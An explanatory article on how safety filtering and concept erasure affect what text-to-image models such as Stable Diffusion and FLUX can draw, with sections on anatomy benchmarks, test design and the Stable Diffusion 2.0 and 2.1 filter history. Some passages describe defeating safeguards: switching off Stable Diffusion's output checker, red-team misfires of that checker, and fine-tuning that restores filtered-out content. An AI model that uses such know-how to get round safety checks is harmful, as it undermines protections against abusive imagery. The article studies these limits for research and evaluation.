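# How safety filtering affects what image generation models can draw

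## How image generators learn, and where safety filters act

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train the model, a neural network, on a very large collection of captioned images, usually from the web. Web collections include pornography and gore, and a network trained on them can produce both. Many developers therefore filter the collection before training, or alter the finished model so that it no longer draws certain things.

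Users and researchers have reported that these measures also weaken harmless abilities. The best-known complaint is about how Stable Diffusion 2.0 draws human bodies. Stability AI released the model in 2022 after removing explicit images from its training data. Judging whether a filter could do such damage requires some idea of what a model learns from its training images.

### Learning to remove noise

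Much of the research on filtering uses Stable Diffusion because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). The model has three parts. An autoencoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns words into numbers. A denoising network generates the latent for a new image.

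In each training step, the program takes a captioned image, shrinks it to a latent and adds random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the picture survives. The denoising network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the encoded caption, and estimates the noise. The training procedure compares this estimate with the noise it really added, then nudges the network's weights to reduce the error. The quantity to minimise is

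$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at noise level $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate. The average runs over images, captions and noise. Nothing in the formula refers to anatomy. The network gets better at bodies only because it is easier to guess the noise on top of a body if the weights already reflect how bodies tend to look. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 550,000 such steps at 256 by 256 pixels and another 850,000 at 512 by 512, with 2,048 images in each step.

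To draw a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. The prompt guides this process through cross-attention layers, which compare each position in the picture with each piece of the encoded text and bring in information from the pieces that match. Finally, the autoencoder expands the clean latent into an image.

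Training all three parts from scratch is expensive. Developers normally train only the denoising network and keep ready-made versions of the other two frozen, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from a version of CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar numbers. Filtering the generator's training images does not change a frozen text encoder, so the encoder may still distinguish "nude" from "clothed" even when the denoising network has had almost no examples from which to learn how to draw the difference.

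### LAION-5B

The early Stable Diffusion models learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image–text pairs. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the research group LAION assembled it. The group began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt text, the description a site's author attaches for screen readers and search engines. It used CLIP to measure how well each image matched its text and dropped the poor matches. This step alone discarded around 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates. Stable Diffusion used the English-language part, 2.32 billion pairs, along with subsets selected for high resolution and for visual appeal.

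The group left most of the offensive material in the dataset. It ran a classifier over the images, gave each one a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be "not safe for work" (NSFW), and let users of the dataset decide what to do with the score. The classifier flagged about 3 percent of the images, or roughly 175 million. For Stable Diffusion 2, Stability AI dropped images whose score, called punsafe, was above 0.1, a cut-off it describes as conservative.

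LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset, Re-LAION-5B, after investigators found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the original. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION compared the dataset with more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known illegal images and web addresses, and removed 2,236 links. Fingerprint matching removes almost nothing by accident, but it cannot find an image that nobody has catalogued. Classifiers remove far more material, and the disputes are over those removals.

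### Four places to intervene

Developers can filter the training data. After training, they can edit the model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, a method researchers call concept erasure. Once the model is in use, they can screen both the prompts and the pictures before anyone sees them.

Commercial services tend to combine several of these. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes classifiers that screen the training data, a language model that refuses some requests before drawing starts, and a monitor that checks both the inputs and the finished image. OpenAI tested the full system on prompts written to provoke forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0 percent of the prompts ended in a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. The safeguards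 blocked 89.1 percent of sexual prompts. A refusal from a hosted service is therefore poor evidence about what its model can draw.

Such filters are less useful to a company that publishes its model's weights, because it cannot force anyone to run them. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, supplies filters and requires their use in some of its licences. According to its paper *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company also removes nude and pornographic material from its training data, then fine-tunes the trained model to suppress certain concepts.

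Only data filtering and weight editing change what the model is able to draw. Stable Diffusion's original output checker leaves the model unchanged and screens its finished pictures. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) describes how the checker works, based on its public code. After the model draws a picture, CLIP's image encoder converts it to a vector (a list of numbers), and the checker measures how closely that vector's direction matches that of each of 17 stored vectors representing sexual concepts. If the similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black rectangle. Three more stored vectors represent depictions of children, and a match with any of them makes the other 17 tests stricter.

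The checker made some odd mistakes. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blacked out 8 of 15 attempts, but it blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden or "a woman". The engineer Vicki Boykis reports in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that it blocked a picture of dolphins. In each case the model had already drawn the picture, so anyone running the model on their own machine could switch the checker off and rerun the prompt to see it. Switching the checker off would not make up for a lack of dolphins in the model's training data.

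Some methods steer the image away from unsafe content while the network is removing noise. Like prompt and output screens, they leave the model's weights unchanged. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out that once the code and weights are public, a user can remove any of these safeguards and run the model without them.

A change to the model itself need not be total or permanent. Creţu and colleagues found that further training on 1,000 images of children largely undid the effect of having filtered children out. But restoring an ability this way takes suitable images, some skill and computing time, none of which an ordinary user typing a prompt has.

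### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A training-data filter is a classifier with a cut-off score. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes in some detail how OpenAI built one for its 2022 image generator. Staff wrote a specification of what counted as violent or sexual, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each, and trained a classifier on them. They then repeatedly selected images that were difficult for the classifier, had people label them, and retrained it. Finally, they ran the classifier over the whole dataset of hundreds of millions of images and removed those that scored past the cut-off.

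Such a filter can miss a harmful image or remove a harmless one (a false positive). For a given classifier, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. For example, a higher setting on Stable Diffusion's output checker makes the filter stronger but also blocks more benign images, according to a code comment quoted by Boykis.

False positives can outnumber correct removals even when the classifier is good, because most images on the web are harmless. If 3 percent of a million images are explicit, a hypothetical filter that catches 95 percent of the explicit ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would remove 28,500 explicit images and 48,500 harmless ones.

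OpenAI's filters removed roughly 5 percent of the dataset, and most of what they removed broke no rule. The company deliberately preferred false positives to misses, reasoning that it could always teach a model something new later, whereas making a model forget is much harder. That holds only if the developer notices what is missing and adds it back. For the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI changed the threshold on its broad filters for sexual and violent content and added narrower filters for particular sub-categories, such as graphic sexualization, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

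### Intended loss and collateral loss

Collateral loss is a drop in a model's ability to draw things the filter was not meant to block. If a developer removes pornography from the training data and the model then draws pornography badly, that is not collateral loss, because the filter has worked.

Whether a lost ability is an intended effect or a side effect depends on the developer's aim, which is often broader than preventing illegal or plainly harmful images. Image models can combine things that never appeared together in training. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might merge them, so removing abuse images from the training data does not ensure that the model can't produce new ones. Black Forest Labs gives this as a reason for filtering lawful material, since a user could combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. This policy intentionally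 makes the model less useful to an illustrator who wants a classical nude. Creţu and colleagues describe a more extreme case, an earlier experiment in which researchers removed all images of people from the training data and the resulting model, as intended, could not draw people at all.

Collateral loss can happen in four ways. The simplest is the false positive, where the filter removes harmless images and leaves the model with fewer to learn from. A classifier for sexual content errs on images that resemble sexual content, so its mistakes are probably concentrated in images of bare skin, swimwear and close physical contact. Losing a random 5 percent of several hundred million images would have little visible effect, but with mistakes concentrated this way, a few subjects could lose far more than 5 percent of their images.

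Even a filter with no false positives could do damage, because the images it correctly removes also show other things. An explicit photograph also contains hands, feet, faces, furniture and a pose. The clearest example comes from Creţu and colleagues, who filtered out images of children rather than explicit images and trained models on the remaining data. Photographs of playgrounds usually include children, and the models had more trouble producing a playground when asked for a "playground". They were also less likely to show a young woman when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

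Filtering also changes the proportions of the images that remain. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75 percent of the dogs and 50 percent of the cats, the remaining images are two-thirds cats, and a model trained on them will probably draw more cats than dogs. Developers can correct for this by giving each remaining dog image double weight in training, but this does not restore a breed or pose that the filter removed completely.

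Weight editing leaves the training images in place, but an edit aimed at one concept can spill over into related ones because a network doesn't store each concept separately. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) found this in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* when they erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion. When they altered only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, the model lost his style for prompts that named him and kept other artists' styles nearly intact. When they altered the remaining layers, traces of Van Gogh also vanished from pictures in other painters' styles. They recommend this second, broader edit for nudity, even though it has more spillover, because nude figures can appear when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

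### Does a model need nudes to learn anatomy?

The sharpest disagreement about filtering is over whether a model needs to learn from nude images to draw people well. Some users say it does, much as art students learn by drawing from life. Clothes hide how a thigh joins a hip or how a torso twists, so a model trained only on clothed people must infer the rest. Others say a model needs only plenty of images of people in varied poses, which photographs of swimmers, dancers and athletes can supply. This second view has some support because models can combine things they learned separately, such as bare limbs from some photographs and unusual poses from others.

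One controlled experiment appears to support the second view. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, including one with none, and found that filtering did not measurably reduce image quality on three standard measures. I would not rely heavily on this result for anatomy.

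## How a lost ability can be measured

Friedrich and colleagues checked image quality with FID, CLIPScore and ImageReward, three of the usual scores for image generators. Each reduces thousands of images to a single number, so a model can lose one ability almost completely while that number barely changes.

### Scores for the whole model

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A program passes every image through Inception, an older network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final decision. It then treats each set of images as a bell-shaped cloud of points and calculates

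$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average vectors of the real and generated images. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ record how much each of the 2,048 numbers varies and which of them vary together, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term grows when the two clouds have different centres, and the rest grows when they have different shapes, so a lower score is better.

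A mangled hand affects FID only as far as it changes the numbers Inception produces, and hardly any of the 1,000 categories Inception was trained on are kinds of people. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images*, consider FID too coarse to pick out distorted bodies. FID is also calculated without the prompts, so a model that drew a perfect cat for every "dog" and a perfect dog for every "cat" could keep its score.

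CMMD is a newer alternative that uses CLIP's image vectors and drops the assumption of bell-shaped clouds. It relies on a similarity function $k$, which is 1 for two identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. Up to a constant factor,

$$\mathrm{CMMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are real images and $y$ and $y'$ generated ones. If the two sets are alike, a generated image resembles a real one about as much as two real images resemble each other, and the terms cancel. CLIP learned from captions on a huge range of subjects, so its vectors probably carry more information about poses and activities than Inception's do.

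The choice of features and formula can change the result a lot. When Friedrich and colleagues cut their training set from 8 million images to 100,000, FID improved slightly on ordinary captions, from 27.9 to 26.5, and got a little worse on their safety test prompts, from 40.3 to 44.0. On the pictures from those prompts, a distance of the same type as CMMD, using features from a network called DINO, roughly doubled, from 36.4 to 71.1. They interpret the jump as a loss of variety.

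CLIPScore measures how closely CLIP's vector for a picture points in the same direction as its vector for the prompt, averaged over all prompts. It works reasonably well for detecting missing objects but is much less useful for anatomical errors, because a picture of a woman with three arms doing yoga is still a good match for "a woman doing yoga".

A model that predicts which images people prefer may be poor at detecting malformed bodies. In *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) tested two such models on 4,180 generated images that annotators had checked for malformed bodies. The models were ImageReward, which learned from people's rankings of images generated from the same prompt, and HPS v2. They calculated how often each model scored a randomly chosen sound image above a randomly chosen malformed one. Both did so less than 50 percent of the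 time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the more attractive images were also busier, with more hands that could be malformed.

Training a model to draw better bodies gives a more direct check. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with the open model FLUX.1-dev in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*. The share of pictures with anatomical errors fell from 41.7 to 28.9 percent, while ImageReward rose only slightly, from 1.037 to 1.102. A simpler version of their training cut errors almost as much, to 29.3 percent, but a newer preference score, HPS v3, fell from 10.3 to 9.7, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the model had got worse. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) gives a smaller example, a yoga pose on which CLIPScore, HPS v2 and an aesthetic score all differed markedly from human judgement.

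### How averages hide a loss

A narrow loss may barely change the average score on a test, even if every picture is judged perfectly. Suppose 2 percent of the prompts ask for a pose that a filter has affected, and success on those prompts falls from 80 percent to 40 percent. Average success over the whole test falls by only 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 percentage points.

A drop that small is hard to distinguish from chance variation. If the unfiltered model succeeds on 80 percent of all prompts, a tester would need about 40,000 pictures from each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. The tester would need only about 23 pictures from each model if all the prompts were affected ones.

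FID and CMMD dilute the loss even more. If researchers compared the two models' pictures directly and 2 percent had changed, the average vector would move only 2 percent as far as if all of them had changed in the same way. FID's first term squares that distance, which leaves 0.04 percent of the effect, and CMMD involves the same squaring. Researchers normally compare each model's pictures with real photographs instead. The score can then move in either direction, because the generated pictures already differ from the photographs and losing an ability might bring their average closer.

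### Testing one ability at a time

A simple way to test for a lost ability is to ask for it by name. For example, a tester can write prompts for a handstand, generate pictures with both models and count the successes. Both models should use the same random seeds. A seed fixes the noise that a picture starts from, and some noise leads to better pictures, so sharing seeds removes some of the luck from the comparison. This helps most when one model is an edited copy of the other, because the two will often turn the same noise into similar pictures, while separately trained models may produce quite different ones.

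One picture per prompt is weak evidence of what a model can do with that prompt. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts from their safety test through a filtered model, using 16 seeds for each. The model never drew an unsafe picture for 57 percent of the prompts, and it always did for 2 percent. For the other 40 percent or so, the result depended on the seed. Results for prompts that ask for a handstand probably vary with the seed too.

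People are the natural choice to judge which pictures succeed, provided they don't know which model drew each one, but they need clear rules. Ma and colleagues told their annotators that a strange pose is not a deformity if a human body can get into it, and suggested that annotators try the pose when in doubt. The rules were also more lenient for anime, where artists often leave out finger joints.

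People still disagree about which hands are malformed. For *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to look for malformed hands in 600 generated images. Agreement between pairs of raters averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hard cases included small or blurred hands, stylised pictures, crowds and partly hidden fingers. The raters' majority vote missed 38 percent of the hands marked as malformed in the labels that came with the images.

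Software can check far more pictures than people can. To test whether a concept is present at all, a tester can use an object detector or a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. This check is worth running even when the question is about quality. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *MagicMirror* that some models tended to keep hands out of view or leave out the requested subject altogether. Their benchmark, MagicBench, therefore counts a picture without its subject as a failure, so that a model can't get full marks for hands by never showing them.

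Judging whether a body is well formed is harder. When Burgess and colleagues gave vision-language models only a list of errors to look for, GPT-4o caught 13.5 percent of the malformed bodies and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 43.5 percent. Both models are now old, but they caught 86.5 and 90.6 percent after the researchers supplied labelled examples, refined the instructions and split the job by type of error, though false alarms also rose somewhat.

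A different weakness of purpose-built detectors is that they may not work on unfamiliar pictures. The detector that Wang, Zhang and Zhang trained had an F1 score of 0.87 on their own dataset but 0.61 on another group's. An F1 score is high only if a detector catches most errors and raises few false alarms. A detector trained on one generator's mistakes could miss the mistakes that filtering causes.

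An imperfect detector also shrinks the measured difference between two models. Suppose it catches a share $s$ of malformed bodies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of sound ones. If the true rate of malformed bodies rises by $\Delta$, the measured rate rises by only $(s - f)\Delta$. With 60 percent caught and 10 percent wrongly flagged, a 20-point rise is measured as a 10-point rise. The formula assumes that the detector works equally well on both models' pictures, so a person should check a sample from each.

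### Benchmarks for human anatomy

The best recent benchmark for anatomy is probably HAF-Bench, which Li and colleagues released in 2026. A language model wrote its 500 prompts, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones. There are 100 prompts each for individual body parts, meaningful hand gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and whole-body poses. Google's Gemini-3-Pro grades each picture as a pass or fail. The researchers instructed it to flag only severe and obvious errors, such as a sixth finger, a joint bent in an impossible direction, or an arm that merges with the furniture, and to pass the picture if unsure.

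Eleven people judged the benchmark's pictures in the same way, and Gemini-3-Pro agreed with them in 82 percent of cases. That is decent, but raw agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy. People found errors in 97.5 percent of the pictures from SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, so a judge that failed every picture would have agreed with them on SDXL just as often.

HAF-Bench's published scores cover only two unmodified models, while MagicBench covers fourteen. For MagicBench, Wang, Hu and colleagues had people label about 340,000 generated images and trained a detector on the labels. They then ran the detector on pictures generated from 800 prompts, 300 of them for pictures of people. In a separate test on human anatomy, the detector flagged 62 percent of the malformed images, and 90 percent of the images it flagged were malformed. The table gives the share of pictures that failed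 on human anatomy, so lower is better.

| Model | MagicBench (detector) | HAF-Bench (Gemini-3-Pro) | HAF-Bench (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 73.0% | – | – |
| SDXL | 67.7% | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 60.7% | – | – |
| Qwen-Image | 55.9% | – | – |
| GPT-image-1 | 55.0% | – | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | 54.0% | 41.7% | 45.2% |

MagicBench uses one picture per prompt, so each of its figures is based on about 300 pictures and has a margin of error of five or six points. The gap between Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL could be. FLUX.1-dev and GPT-image-1 are effectively tied.

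Different benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. Ma and colleagues tested four models on 500 prompts with their own detector, and only Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew undistorted people more than half the time. FLUX.1-dev did worse than Stable Diffusion 3.5 on this test but better on MagicBench. An expert who reviewed 200 of the detector's results judged nearly 80 percent of them correct, so detector errors could easily reverse a close ranking.

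The error rate also depends heavily on the prompts. Li and colleagues also ran FLUX.1-dev on 1,250 descriptions of acrobatics, dance, cosplay, drama and film scenes from an existing dataset, and its error rate was 22.3 percent, about half its rate on HAF-Bench. Wang, Hu and colleagues think FLUX.1-dev beat some newer models on MagicBench because it tends to draw people in stable, common poses. This is a serious problem for studies of filtering, because a filtered model that could no longer draw unusual poses, and drew people standing up instead, might get a better anatomy score. A useful prompt therefore has to specify the pose, and the tester has to check that the picture shows it.

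None of these three benchmarks scored Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 or 2.1, so they can't settle whether filtering damaged version 2.0. They also leave out the newest commercial models. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave GPT Image 2 a score of 9.48 out of 10 for picture quality and GPT Image 1 only 5.20. Those ratings cover quality in general, but the gap is so large that GPT Image 1's 55 percent failure rate is a poor guide to OpenAI's later models.

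### Designing a fair test

The effect of a filter can be measured by comparing two models that have the same design, text encoder, captions and number of training steps, and differ only in filtering. Comparing released models doesn't isolate this effect, because successive versions differ in many other ways. A third model, trained after deleting the same number of images at random, is a useful addition. If it loses the same abilities, the loss comes mainly from having less data, more than from which images the filter removed.

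The tester then groups prompts by how close they are to the removed content. For a filter that targets explicit images, close prompts might ask for swimmers, wrestlers and yoga poses, intermediate prompts could ask for people in everyday clothes, and distant prompts for bicycles and harbours. For the filter on images of children that Creţu and colleagues studied, "playground" and "mother" would be close prompts. The tester should fix the groups before seeing any results, because out of 50 undamaged concepts tested separately at the 5 percent level, two or three will look changed by chance.

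The quantity of interest is the change on close prompts minus the change on distant ones:

$$D = (F_{\text{close}} - U_{\text{close}}) - (F_{\text{distant}} - U_{\text{distant}})$$

where $F$ and $U$ are the success rates of the filtered and unfiltered models. Suppose success falls from 80 to 68 percent on close prompts and from 90 to 87 percent on distant ones. Then $D$ is −12 − (−3), or −9 points. The subtraction removes the 3 points that the filtered model lost everywhere, perhaps because its training run went slightly worse.

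Comparing close prompts with distant ones works only if a generally weaker model would lose about as much on both. Wrestlers are harder to draw than harbours, so a weaker model might lose more on wrestlers even if the filter had not specifically affected them. The distant group should therefore include difficult subjects with many connected parts, such as galloping horses or the spokes and chain of a bicycle.

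Smaller losses take more pictures to detect. Suppose the unfiltered model succeeds on 80 percent of prompts in both groups, the filter does no harm to distant prompts, and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss at the 5 percent level. A 40-point loss on close prompts then takes about 35 pictures per group from each model, a 10-point loss about 540, and a 5-point loss about 2,100. These figures treat every picture as independent, but pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so many prompts with a few seeds each are better than a few prompts with many seeds. For a 10-point loss, 200 prompts per group with five seeds each would be sensible.

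Drawing more pictures can't make up for training too few copies of a model. Friedrich and colleagues trained five copies of their filtered model that differed only in the random training seed. Each copy drew 50,000 pictures for the safety test, yet the share of unsafe pictures ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 percent. For the five unfiltered copies, it ranged only from 21.6 to 22.0 percent. The exact figures are a little doubtful, since the first row and first column of the published table are identical, which looks like a copying error. Two later runs of the filtered model also gave almost identical results.

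The published confidence interval for the filtered model, 16.7 to 18.8 percent, was calculated from 25 measurements from only five training runs. Using the five runs' averages instead widens it to roughly 15 to 20 percent. The filtered model is still clearly safer, but a smaller difference could easily have become inconclusive.

Anatomy scores may vary more or less than this between training runs. If $D$ had a standard deviation of about 2 points from one run to the next, three runs of each model would have a good chance of detecting a loss of about 6 points, and five runs of each a loss of about 4, given plenty of pictures from every run. Five runs of each of the two models makes ten. The main runs in Friedrich and colleagues' study averaged about 120 GPU-hours each, so ten would take about 1,200, which a research group working with a small model could afford. Nobody is likely to train a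 large commercial model ten times for this, so evidence about those models has to come from looser comparisons.

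## Reports on released models: Stable Diffusion 2.0, 2.1 and 3 Medium

Most of these looser comparisons involve Stable Diffusion. Anyone could download each new version, so users could rerun their old prompts and see what had got worse. They blamed the NSFW filter for bad anatomy after version 2.0 in 2022, and again after Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in 2024. The evidence is much better for 2.0, mainly because Stability AI itself linked the filter to the problem.

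### Version 2.0 and the reason for its filter

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, about three months after the first public version. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a new text encoder, a larger image size and a new selection of training data. A team at the company had selected the more attractive images in LAION-5B, and LAION's classifier then removed adult content from this subset, using a strict punsafe cut-off of 0.1.

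Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI and ran it at the time, explained the filter to users on Discord. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he worried that an open model able to draw both children and pornography might combine them into child abuse imagery. He concluded that the model could include only one of the two, so the company removed pornography. Mostaque also complained that none of his critics had given a sensible reason for releasing a model with both.

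This argument supports removing sexual images, but it doesn't require a cut-off as low as 0.1. That cut-off also removes an image with a score of 0.15, which the classifier rates as 85 percent likely to be harmless. If swimmers, dancers and people in summer clothes often score that high, the training data loses many images of bodies that the filter wasn't meant to remove.

Users objected to 2.0 at once. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* describes the mood on the model's Reddit forum, where "a step back" was among the milder comments. People were angriest that prompts such as "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular fantasy artist, had stopped working. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, lists the same complaints about artists' styles, celebrities and NSFW pictures. Neither of these early articles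 mentions malformed bodies, and The Decoder's doesn't either.

The model card for 2.0 warns that "faces and people in general may not be generated properly", but this is probably boilerplate. Stability AI based the card on the one for version 1, and the same sentence appears in the card for 2.1, which was supposed to fix the problem. The best evidence that 2.0 had trouble with people is what the company wrote two weeks later.

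### Version 2.1 and the looser filter

In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates* (7 December 2022), Stability AI reported that the new dataset had made 2.0 better at architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. But the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company said it had responded to users by making the filter less aggressive and training the model further, and that 2.1 was better at anatomy and hands.

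Stability AI's account deserves some weight because the company had the dataset, could see what the filter had removed, and had no obvious reason to blame its own safety measure if the fault was elsewhere. However, it didn't report how many images of people the filter had removed, and it illustrated the improvement with sample pictures instead of scores. The prompt for one of these pictures, a portrait of a woman, also included instructions to avoid a "poorly drawn face", "poorly drawn hands" and anything "deformed".

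The company also described a shortage of images of people in general, not of nudes. It said the new filter setting reduced false positives, so the old one had been removing harmless pictures. If that is what hurt 2.0, the episode is evidence that an overly strict filter can damage a model, but it is little evidence about whether a model has to train on nude images to draw clothed people.

According to the model card for 2.1, which Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* reproduces, Stability AI trained the finished 768-pixel version of 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the cut-off still at 0.1, then raised it to 0.98 for 155,000 more. Perhaps the run was already under way when the complaints came in. The 512-pixel version had 220,000 extra steps, all at 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*.

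A cut-off of 0.98 is very lax. The filter removes only images that the classifier rates as almost certainly NSFW, so an image with a score of 0.97 stays in. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on safety in fast image generators, uses a cut-off of 0.2 on LAION-Pop, a selection from LAION-5B, and calls that conservative. More than 90 percent of the images in LAION-Pop score below 0.2. Raising the cut-off to 0.98 there would let back in some of the rest, all of which have higher NSFW scores than the images already kept.

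Stability AI said that the filter for 2.1 "still stripped out adult content". This may well be true of the most blatant pornography, since classifiers often give extreme scores to easy cases, but it is unlikely to be true of adult content as a whole. If the scores were accurate probabilities, at least nine in ten of the images scored between 0.9 and 0.98 would be NSFW, and the filter would have kept them all. The number of such images depends on how the scores are distributed, and the company published no figures. A later paragraph in the model card for 2.1 still describes the training data as filtered at 0.1, the stricter threshold used for 2.0, apparently because someone copied it from the 2.0 card.

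Version 2.1 could draw nudes. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion for images in the style of Miles Johnston, an artist known for surreal pencil drawings. Version 1.5 produced nude women, while 2.1 produced a mixture of nude women and disturbing close-ups of faces. The ability may not have come from the loosely filtered final stage of training, because 2.0 still produced many inappropriate images on the sexual prompts in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). Either way, 2.1 is hard to reconcile with Mostaque's rule that an open model should not contain both children and NSFW material.

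The looser filter applied to only a small part of 2.1's training. The 768-pixel version of 2.0 had trained for 1.69 million steps, so the 155,000 steps at 0.98 are about 8 percent of the total. For the 512-pixel version, the share is about 14 percent. If such a short stage did repair the anatomy, 2.0 must already have learned a good deal about bodies from the strictly filtered data. This would fit the finding by Creţu and colleagues that a little further training can restore much of what a filter removed.

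### What else changed between the versions

Stability AI changed much more than the safety filtering between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, though popular accounts attribute the difference between the two models to the filtering.

| | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP |
| NSFW cut-off | none | 0.1 | 0.98 in the final stage |
| Starting point | earlier version 1 model | random weights | 2.0 |
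| Default picture width | 512 pixels | 512 or 768 | 512 or 768 |
| Minimum aesthetic score | 5 for one of its subsets | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The new text encoder is the strongest alternative to the filter as an explanation. Changing the encoder affects how precisely a prompt such as "a woman doing a handstand" specifies the pose, and which phrases work. Users of version 1 had found phrases that made pictures look better, and the name of Greg Rutkowski was a favourite. If a user reused an old prompt in 2.0 and the name no longer had an effect, the figure might come out worse even if the denoising network could draw bodies as well as before.

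Mostaque warned that people would need time to get used to prompting the new model. In *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, Willison (2022) calls 2.0 "a very different model" on which many old tricks no longer worked. Negative prompts, which describe what the picture should not contain, did work. The early complaints are therefore hard to interpret, since some came from people who had not yet learned how to use the model.

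Negative prompts probably don't account for much of the anatomy problem, though. Stability AI claimed only that asking for fewer fingers "occasionally fixes" a hand with too many. *BodyMetric* (Andreou, Vivek and colleagues, 2024), a study from Amazon, added phrases such as "deformed body" to the negative prompts for several Stable Diffusion models and found that most of the models still drew unrealistic bodies.

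Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 is more informative, because both use the same text encoder, the same basic design and much the same data. The encoder therefore can't explain any improvement between them. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) describes 2.1 as a continuation of 2.0 with a "much more lenient" filter. Stability AI said 2.1 had more data, more training and looser filtering, so the extra training could also explain an improvement.

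To separate the effect of the filter change from that of the extra training, the company would have had to train a second copy of 2.0 for the same 210,000 extra steps with the cut-off kept at 0.1. The 2.1 release does not include such a model. Extra training can improve how a model draws bodies if it is designed to, as Li and colleagues showed with FLUX.1-dev. The same method lowered SDXL's error rate, as judged by people, from 97.5 to 85.7 percent. The extra training for 2.1 was not designed for this. It added about 12 percent more ordinary steps to the model's previous 1.69 million, and that alone seems unlikely to have made a visible difference to hands. The filter change is the most likely cause of the improvement, if the improvement was as large as the company claimed.

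### The lost artists and celebrities

Many users treated the missing artists, the missing celebrities and the badly drawn bodies as a single act of censorship. The Decoder reported that Mostaque said Stability AI had not removed any artist's work from the data or blocked anyone's name. He attributed the missing artists and celebrities to the change of text encoder. OpenAI had trained its CLIP on a private collection full of celebrities and artists, while LAION's collection had far fewer, so the new encoder learned less about what their names referred to. Meyer also separates the causes, attributing the NSFW change to the training data and the changes to artists and celebrities to the way the model encodes text.

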